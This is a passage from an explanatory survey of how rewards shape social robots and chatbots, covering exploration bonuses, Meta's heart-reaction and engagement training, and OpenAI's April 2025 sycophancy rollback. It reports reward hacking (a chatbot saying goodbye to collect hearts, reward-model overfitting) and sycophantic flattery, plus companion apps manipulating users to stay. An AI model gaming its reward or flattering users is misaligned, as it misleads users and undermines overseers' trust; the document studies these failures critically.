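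If a fully satisfied user hears only jokes from now on, their expected satisfaction drops once, from 3 to 2, and the robot loses 10 points. The expected change is zero after that, but the robot earns the bonus with every joke. If γ is 0.9, the bonuses add up to 1.58 / (1 − 0.9), or 15.8 points. The robot therefore gains nearly 6 points by telling jokes for ever, and nothing by asking questions that would keep the user satisfied.

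The earlier derivation explains why such a small bonus has such a large effect. SVR multiplies the value of each state by 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here, but leaves the bonus at full size. In this example, the robot chooses the jokes whenever γ is above about 0.84. The bonus therefore misleads a more far-sighted robot more easily, the opposite of what designers would normally hope for.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television with unpredictable pictures in a maze and trained agents with rewards for events they could not predict. The television drastically slowed their learning, though some eventually found the goal consistently. Such an agent would seek the most random outcomes even if it had a perfect model of its world.

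One remedy is to reward exploration only while the robot still has something to learn. The bonus for Lindsey, the museum robot, shrank each time it tried an action, regardless of how people reacted. Hou and colleagues instead reward an agent for improving its predictions since the last update. Under their method, the care robot's joke would earn a bonus while the robot was learning how the user reacts to jokes, and on average no bonus once its estimates were accurate. In tests with mazes and Atari games, the method explored more states and reached higher scores than the alternatives, but they did not test it with people.

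The permanent bonus can help when a user changes. Martins (2018) argues in his thesis, *Towards Autonomous Interaction for User-Adaptive Social Robots*, that such a change makes the robot's predictions less certain, so ISVR encourages it to explore again. But the predictions adjust slowly because the robot never discards old observations. After 50 identical reactions followed by five of a different kind, the bonus for that action has risen from 0 to 0.44, but the robot still gives the new reaction a probability of only 9%.

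### Trials that rewarded satisfaction alone

Martins and colleagues also ran seven trials with people and the GrowMu robot. They removed health, time of day, food and candy. The state consisted of the user's satisfaction and the robot's volume and distance. The robot could ask a question, move closer or further away, or speak more loudly or softly. After each action, it estimated the user's state by talking to them. The reward was ISVR, with V equal to 10 times satisfaction.

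The trials therefore left out the conflict between what pleases people and what is good for them, which was the main reason for giving values to whole states. They also resemble the earlier system that Martins describes in the thesis, which learned which action a user expected in each situation and aimed only to satisfy the user. Martins lists that aim as one of the system's limitations, along with its inability to plan more than one step ahead.

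Each trial lasted about ten minutes, enough for the robot to try around ten of the 135 combinations of 27 states and five actions. Its uncertainty fell slightly and its total reward rose, but the total again included the bonus. Martins and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could not keep people in the best states in so short a time. They are right that the method can run on a real robot, but they did not compare that robot with one that did not learn, so the trials cannot show that anyone benefited from the adaptation.

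If someone politely reports being fully satisfied every time, the value never changes, so all the actions look equally good and the robot chooses between them based on the bonus alone. If people do report changes, the robot can also raise its reward by getting them to expect less or want something else, which would count as an improvement under V.

According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the wider project tried GrowMu in nine everyday uses with older people and their carers, who found it useful and motivating. The project team still saw problems when the robot moved around cluttered rooms or held conversations in crowded ones. These findings concern the robot as a whole, so they are not evidence about the reward.

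### A reward written around care goals

People with dementia often ask the same question repeatedly, which can exhaust their carers. In *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia*, Yuan, Sadovnik and colleagues (2021) designed a robot that always answers and may then ask a question of its own. The robot's questions are meant to distract the person from the repetition and give them some mental exercise without being too hard.

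These goals are built into the reward, which does not measure whether the person enjoyed the exchange. The robot earns 1 point for a relevant reply to an easy question ("Would you like some tea?"), 2 for a moderate one and 3 for a difficult one ("What do you think about this tea?"). An irrelevant reply earns half a point, because Yuan and colleagues consider it meaningful too. If the person does not respond, the robot loses 0.2 points for an easy question, 0.4 for a moderate one and 0.6 for a difficult one. Answering without a follow-up earns nothing.

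The robot chooses how hard its questions are and how often to ask them, from 10% of the time to always. Yuan and colleagues trained it separately on simulated people with different degrees of impairment and engagement. The table shows the expected reward for each kind of follow-up, calculated from their response rates:

| Simulated user | Engagement | Easy | Moderate | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
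| Moderate dementia | High | 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Moderate dementia | Medium | 0.67 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Moderate dementia | Low | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Severe dementia | High | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.52 |

For the user with moderate dementia, the robot learned to ask easier questions as engagement fell, as these figures would suggest. The highly engaged user gives a relevant answer to 70% of easy questions and 50% of difficult ones, but difficult questions still bring more reward on average because a relevant answer to one is rewarded three times as much. A designer who cared more about sparing people failure might choose different reward values.

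For the user with severe dementia, every follow-up loses points on average. The robot learned to ask easy questions 10% of the time, the lowest rate available, and would presumably have asked none if allowed. This could be considerate or amount to giving up on someone who rarely replies but likes being spoken to. The robot's choice depends on the penalty for silence. If silence after an easy question lost 0.09 points instead of 0.2, a follow-up would be barely worth asking when this user was highly engaged, and the robot would then ask one every time.

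The robot adapted using only the relevance of the replies, without being told the diagnosis, and its learning settled within 4,500 simulated exchanges, which would be a lot to ask of a real person. Yuan and colleagues write that the robot can detect a change in engagement, but each simulated user's engagement stayed fixed throughout training. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can learn a suitable policy for each level of engagement, but not whether it would notice someone becoming tired halfway through a conversation.

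The simulation also ends each exchange after one reply, so it cannot show whether follow-up questions reduce the original problem, repetition. Extending it would require care with the reward. If the robot maximised its total over a whole day, each repeated question would give it another chance to earn up to 3 points, and a robot that distracted someone from asking again would earn less.

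## Meta's chatbots trained on love reactions and engagement

The care robots learned from simulated users, or from a few people for about ten minutes each. A company with a popular chatbot can learn from the reactions of millions of people who use it for their own reasons. But the company has a commercial interest in how much they use it. Two obvious targets are the number of messages people send and the share of users who come back after a certain time, known as retention.

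Meta, which owns Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, has published detailed accounts of two such projects. One trained a chatbot to get more heart emojis. The other aimed to raise engagement but relied mainly on hired annotators to judge which replies were engaging. Chai Research, a smaller company, had already tried using its customers' behaviour as a reward.

### Chai's engagement training

People use the Chai app to talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on signs that a user liked a reply. One model predicted whether the user would carry on chatting, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third whether the user would do both. The chatbot wrote several replies to each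 message, normally four, and sent the one with the highest score. The reward affected which reply was sent but did not change the chatbot, so this is selection rather than reinforcement learning.

The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies the user asked to redo | Retention at day 30 |
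|---|---|---|---|
| User carries on chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, although the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. Irvine and colleagues had assumed that captivated users would chat longer and return more often. But people also keep typing when a chatbot has misunderstood them, which gives them less reason to come back. The results do not explain why the second version retained more people, since it reduced requests for a new reply no more than the others did.

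Rewarding a chatbot for getting another message from the user can also make it more provocative. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several rewards using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. As at Chai, a reward model chose between candidate replies. When it predicted whether the user would reply at all, controversial replies rose from the original chatbot's 17% to 24.5%, and unfriendly ones rose from 9% to 12.5%. When it predicted whether the user would send a joyful reply of at least five words, the shares were 8.5% and 6%. Annotators preferred only the second version to the original chatbot. Pang and colleagues add that avoiding controversy may also keep a chatbot from discussing serious matters, such as social injustice.

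### Why Meta chose the heart

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the annotators whose preferences developers normally rely on do not represent a chatbot's users, whose goals, circumstances and values vary widely. They therefore trained the Meta AI chatbot partly on its users' reactions, a method they call RLUF.

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to supply training data, and related to longer-term satisfaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but the chatbot has so many users that the researchers could still collect 100,000 examples.

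To check the link with longer-term satisfaction, they compared reactions on a user's first day with whether the user was active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for other differences such as how many messages the user had sent. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

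The relationship between giving hearts and returning is modest. For a user with an even chance of returning, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages given hearts (for example, two in 20 instead of none) corresponds to a rise in that chance from 50% to about 52%. The relationship also may not be causal. Someone enthusiastic about chatbots may give more hearts and be more likely to return, whatever the chatbot writes.

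Hearts also don't represent all users and conversations equally. Han and colleagues found that they cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI. A user who never reacts affects the training only by adding examples without a heart. A reward based on hearts therefore mostly reflects the tastes of people who give them, in the kinds of conversation where they do so. Although these people are real users, they may be as unusual as the annotators.

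### A model that predicts hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They used a million training examples and raised the proportion with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

Reward models normally learn from two replies to the same message, as in the Bradley–Terry method, but here each example had only one. If a user gives a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, it is hard to tell whether the last reply earned it or any polite reply would have. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues discarded one reply from each pair in a public preference dataset. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between replies. But annotators had labelled that dataset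 by judging particular replies, so the test does not cover cases where people react to the whole conversation.

Given one reply that got a heart and one that did not, P[Love] gave the first a higher score about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score also closely tracked the change in hearts when users tried them, with a correlation of 0.95. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to get hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

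The model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely give a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset it.

Han and colleagues trained the chatbot, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3, with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The helpfulness and safety models came from annotators' comparisons and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

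Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply to a prompt in the hearts set could earn a high reward without also scoring well for helpfulness.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. In the table, the changes in hearts come from this live test, and the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

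| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

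Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. By the formula given earlier, a drop of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%. Han and colleagues' claim that the method largely maintained helpfulness is therefore reasonable for that version but harder to defend for the other.

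The most obvious change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and they tended to end the conversation. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the original asks how they are and whether they would like to chat. The reply with the higher P[Love] score says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another example, a user types gibberish several times, and the version with the largest weight on hearts says goodbye after every message.

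Han and colleagues traced this to users often giving hearts as they sign off. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The user may mean the heart for the whole conversation, but the label is attached to the goodbye. P[Love] takes the earlier turns as input, so in principle it could learn that a goodbye is out of place after "hello". But the old chatbot rarely said goodbye so early, so the model probably had few examples to learn from.

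The goodbyes account for only a small part of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each extra goodbye was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, as in the training data, this would add around 20 hearts per million messages, out of an increase of 280. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone or from changes in the conversations.

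The heart rate is the number of hearts divided by the number of messages. If conversations became 22% shorter but each earned as many hearts as before, the rate would rise by 28%. Han and colleagues do not report whether conversations became shorter. A chatbot can also change what people talk about. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) warns that a model can do better in a live test by leading users to send messages that suit it, without answering any particular message better. A bubbly chatbot might attract more of the emotional conversations in which people give hearts anyway.

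Rewarding a museum robot for every stop gave it an incentive to keep visitors on the tour. The heart reward had nearly the opposite effect, because a friendly farewell scored well and a question did not. Many companion chatbots try to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to users' farewells, 200 from each app, and identified six manipulative tactics, including ignoring the farewell and implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Letting people leave is better than manipulating them into staying, but a chatbot that says goodbye at the start of a conversation is not much use.

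Han and colleagues classify only the version with a weight of 0.3 as visibly exploiting the reward, because the other did not repeat its goodbyes. But the milder version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. They suggest that in future training, a reply should earn the reward for hearts only if it also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then count when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

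They also chose hearts partly because of their link with retention, but do not report retention for the live test. The link gives little reason to expect a gain, because the 28% increase in hearts amounts to 0.028 percentage points. If the link were causal, that would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

### Two measures of engagement

Meta's second project concerned AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The creator writes a description, and a language model plays the character. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, starting in early 2024. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025.

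The aim was to raise two measures, called engagement breadth and engagement depth. In a test that lasts D days with n users, breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages:

$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{days on which user } i \text{ engages}}{D}$$

Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all:

$$\text{Depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

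Here Sᵢ is the user's total over the test, such as the number of messages sent.

Breadth and depth can move in opposite directions. Suppose one user sends 60 messages over six days of a week, a second sends six messages on one day, and a third sends none. Breadth is 1/3 and depth is 33 messages. If the second user had not used the app, breadth would be 14% lower, but depth would be 60 messages, or 82% higher, without anyone sending an extra message. Depth is therefore misleading on its own, because a version that puts off occasional users can appear to make everyone else more engaged.

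### Annotators instead of reactions

Meta cannot train a model directly on these measures, because they describe a week of behaviour and the model has to learn what to write in each reply. Nie and colleagues therefore used annotators' preferences as the main reward. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then chose the more engaging of two replies. Some judged replies in past conversations, while others chatted with the character and judged its replies as they went.

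This might seem odd after Han and colleagues' argument that annotators do not represent users. Nie and colleagues found, however, that user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons. They also trained models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user carried on within ten minutes. They judged all of these unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning because of four biases:

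- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early question that clarified what they wanted, but did give one to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs-ups therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- Users tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
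- A user who was already happy or annoyed from earlier turns tended to react accordingly, so the reward model gave too much weight to the earlier mood.

The first two biases match what happened after training on love reactions, when the chatbot asked fewer questions and said more goodbyes. The other two arise because people react to different replies in different conversations, whereas annotators compare two replies at the same point in the same conversation.

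Nie and colleagues still used two of the signals, whether the user carried on the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, to help choose training examples. The system wrote several replies to a real user's message and scored them, and the model learned to imitate the highest-scoring reply if its score was high enough. This limits how far the model can exploit a faulty score, because it only imitates replies a model has already written.

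Nie and colleagues tested reward models on pairs that three annotators had each judged. The models matched a randomly chosen annotator's verdict about 60% of the time and unanimous verdicts 71% of the time. People evidently disagree a good deal about what is engaging, and a single reward model has to average over their tastes.

Each character behaves differently because its creator writes a description of it, but all the characters run on the same trained model, which does not learn a separate reward for each user. Nie and colleagues limited each character to 3% of the training sample so that the most popular ones would not set the style for the rest. To find difficult prompts, they first picked those whose replies had low reward scores, but long conversations tended to score low anyway, and role-play and romantic chats ended up with four times their normal share. They then switched to prompts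 whose replies varied most in score.

The chatbot picked up unwanted habits from earlier turns in the conversation as well as from the reward. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, so using them could not raise the chatbot's reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply during training. The chatbot was copying the style of the earlier turns, so the researchers began cleaning up the prompts as well.

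### Version 12

Meta tested each public version for a week against the one then in use. Before release, the researchers also calculated its win rate, how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. They did this for ordinary users' conversations and for internal ones, in which contractors and staff tried out the characters.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
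|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' results, six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Version 8 had slightly lower breadth, and version 12 had lower depth. Nie and colleagues write that seven versions improved both, but seven is the number that improved each measure taken separately. Four versions had statistically significant gains on both. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%, for version 13. If the changes in depth carried over from each version to the next, they would add up to a rise of about 74% in seven months.

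Images, as well as better replies, contributed to the gains. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only version. In version 10, the model could also send images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement. The breadth results for these two versions may therefore have little to do with the annotators' preferences. Novelty could also affect results over a single week, since people may chat more with a character that has just started sending pictures, then lose interest once the feature is familiar.

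Version 12 had the best win rate on user conversations but did worse with actual users. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting of the reward model. A reward model is most reliable for replies like those the annotators compared. Training a chatbot towards higher scores leads it to produce less familiar replies, some of which the reward model overrates. The policies that exploited simulated callers in telephone systems had the same problem. The warning sign for version 12 was that its win rate on internal conversations had dropped to 43.7%, meaning that the reward model scored the old version higher more often there.

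The reward models were not very accurate, and they went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators in 61% of comparisons from live chats collected at that time, but in only 51% of those from December, barely better than chance. A newer model trained on the December data reached 67%. Recent conversations also helped the chatbot. In one test, a model trained on prompts from users of the latest version had 10.6% more depth than one trained on older prompts.

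After version 12, Nie and colleagues set an upper limit of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They say later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations and the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But with only one clear failure, it is too early to treat any particular gap as a reliable limit.

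### Use is not the same as benefit

Meta's two papers measure how much people used the chatbots and how they reacted, but not whether they were better off for using them. To check the quality of the replies, Han and colleagues measured helpfulness with a model of annotators' judgements, and Nie and colleagues tracked needless refusals, preachy replies and general knowledge. The closest either paper comes to measuring whether people got what they wanted is a test of whether characters followed their descriptions. According to a language model that judged the replies, violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. This matters to someone who has designed a character, but it does not show whether the conversations left users less lonely or took up time they would rather have spent elsewhere. Other researchers have studied users' wellbeing directly.

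Someone may send more messages because the character is good company or because they find it hard to stop. Engagement breadth and depth would rise by the same amount in both cases.

A company that wants people to return can also reward signs that a conversation is going well. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tried this with Ash, a mental health chatbot from their company, Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict many things a user might do after a reply, such as gaining an insight, complaining or returning within a few days. They used simulated users to compare different ways of weighting these predictions.

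Rewarding return visits alone raised predicted retention by only 0.8 percentage points, because a single reply has little visible effect on whether someone comes back next week. Rewarding a mixture of 26 signals raised it by 1.5 points. Rewarding agreement alone did almost as well, but users wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people opening up less rather than feeling better. Rewarding longer messages led users to express more distress and dwell on their troubles.

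The company then gave a version trained on the mixture to about 6,700 real users for three weeks. Retention after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher than in a similar group using the old version. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling, and more often reported taking practical steps, though they agreed with the chatbot more too. These signs are better evidence of benefit than a message count, but the mixture rewarded them, so a chatbot could learn to get users to say such things without helping them. Zhu and colleagues did not measure changes in depression, because too few users complete repeated questionnaires. They also did not test the single-signal versions on real users, because the simulations suggested that those versions could harm vulnerable people.

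## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy when it compromises accuracy or good advice. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts had used a similar signal, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by April 2025, and many of them asked it for personal advice.

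OpenAI gave its account of the update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

### What OpenAI changed

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. For each update, OpenAI's developers test many small changes separately and then combine them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

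The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It says the changes together weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not explain in its post what that signal measures.

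OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon shared examples of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. One person reported that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

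### How a modest reward can change the winner

Suppose a user describes a risky business plan and asks for an opinion. A careful answer points out the risks, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The primary signal P gives the careful answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.75, because both are fluent and address the question. The thumbs signal T gives them 0.50 and 0.80. If w is the weight on thumbs, the total reward is

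$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,T$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how the result depends on the weight:

| Weight on thumbs | Careful answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.755 |
| 0.2 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. The primary signal still has most of the weight at that point, but it scores the two answers almost equally, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one much higher. If developers instead keep the primary signal at full weight and add the thumbs score multiplied by v, the flattering answer wins once v exceeds 1/6.

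The same calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the developers add two new signals that each score the answers as the thumbs signal does. If each has a weight of 0.1, the careful answer wins when only one is added, but the flattering answer wins when both are, because their combined weight is 0.2. OpenAI names only one new reward signal, so this example illustrates its explanation but doesn't reconstruct what happened.

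A small difference in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by

$$e^{\Delta R/\beta}$$

ΔR is the difference between the two answers' rewards, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.01 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With a thumbs weight of 0.1, the trained model is about 4.5 times as likely to give the careful answer as the flattering one. Raising the weight to 0.2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely to give the flattering answer as the careful one.

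Unlike the potential-based hints that Ferreira and Lefèvre used, a reward for thumbs can change which policy is best.

### How much the thumbs data contributed

We don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI has published neither the weights nor an ablation, which would repeat the training with one change left out. Separating the effects of feedback, memory and recent data could take eight versions of the model, one for each combination. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

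It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. OpenAI wrote in April that it already taught its models with signals such as thumbs ratings, but its May post describes an additional reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added such a reward, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to select training examples.

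The flattery may also have started earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Training also used user judgements other than thumbs ratings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. Users can also favour flattery when comparing two answers.

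### Why the update passed review

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations mostly tested whether malicious users could get the model to cause harm and how it answered questions on sensitive topics such as suicide and health. These tests could easily miss flattery of users who aren't malicious, such as someone who wants praise for a bad business plan.

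OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. However, thumbs ratings had also been part of the reward, so, as with Ultes's telephone policies, a better score did not necessarily mean a better conversation.

Experienced staff had also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the positive results, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong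 decision.

The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that an internal team warned about sycophancy in a planned update, but managers put engagement first. It adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the decisive measures of success. The reported warning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, unless it came from outside the hands-on testing. If the report is right, a sycophancy test would have helped only if managers had been willing to hold back a popular update that failed it.

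### New checks, and sycophancy as a penalty

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when live tests looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

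OpenAI also changed its stated aims for feedback, saying it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It described ChatGPT's purpose as helping people explore ideas, make decisions and envision possibilities. That purpose is a better aim than time spent, because a chatbot could serve it in a short conversation. But long-term satisfaction is still an imperfect measure of good advice, because someone can enjoy flattery for months.

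OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used those scores as part of the reward. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests of the fast model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

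These comparisons use the latest version of GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April update, so OpenAI had reduced sycophancy below the level of a model it considered fit for release. The system card does not give the actual rates in the live tests, so we cannot tell how many sycophantic replies remained. If the tests used the same grader as the training, part of the improvement could be specific to that grader. OpenAI still used feedback from users, including their preferences and when they switched models, to help train the program that chooses which GPT-5 model answers.

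Later tests focused on emotional harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and direct people to real-world support. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's standard pre-release checks included emotional reliance, which the *GPT-5.1 System Card* defines as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations that change in response to the model's replies. These tests can reveal problems that a single reply would not. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in the self-harm conversations, but OpenAI released it, noting that live tests had shown no increase in undesirable replies. The company had also gone ahead despite a warning from one kind of test in April 2025, but this time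 it used live tests to check for harmful replies as well as to measure what users liked. The safety results include no sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's.

Outside researchers have also found progress. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

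On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users and those on its cheaper Go plan, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, Infobae reports, and its score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results for flattery, so it doesn't show whether the new version is less flattering.

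Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general had sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the suit alleges that the company concealed features that made ChatGPT extremely flattering to keep people, including minors, on the platform as long as possible.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, although developers could still use it in their own software. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users could not select it, so that figure understates its popularity among people who could. Paying users had to pick it from a menu for each new chat, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people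 loved*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report.

People campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to keep the model, partly for practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts, including some from users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. These users found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex professional tasks, and felt that the switch had wasted their effort. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement also accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would remain and how much notice users would get.

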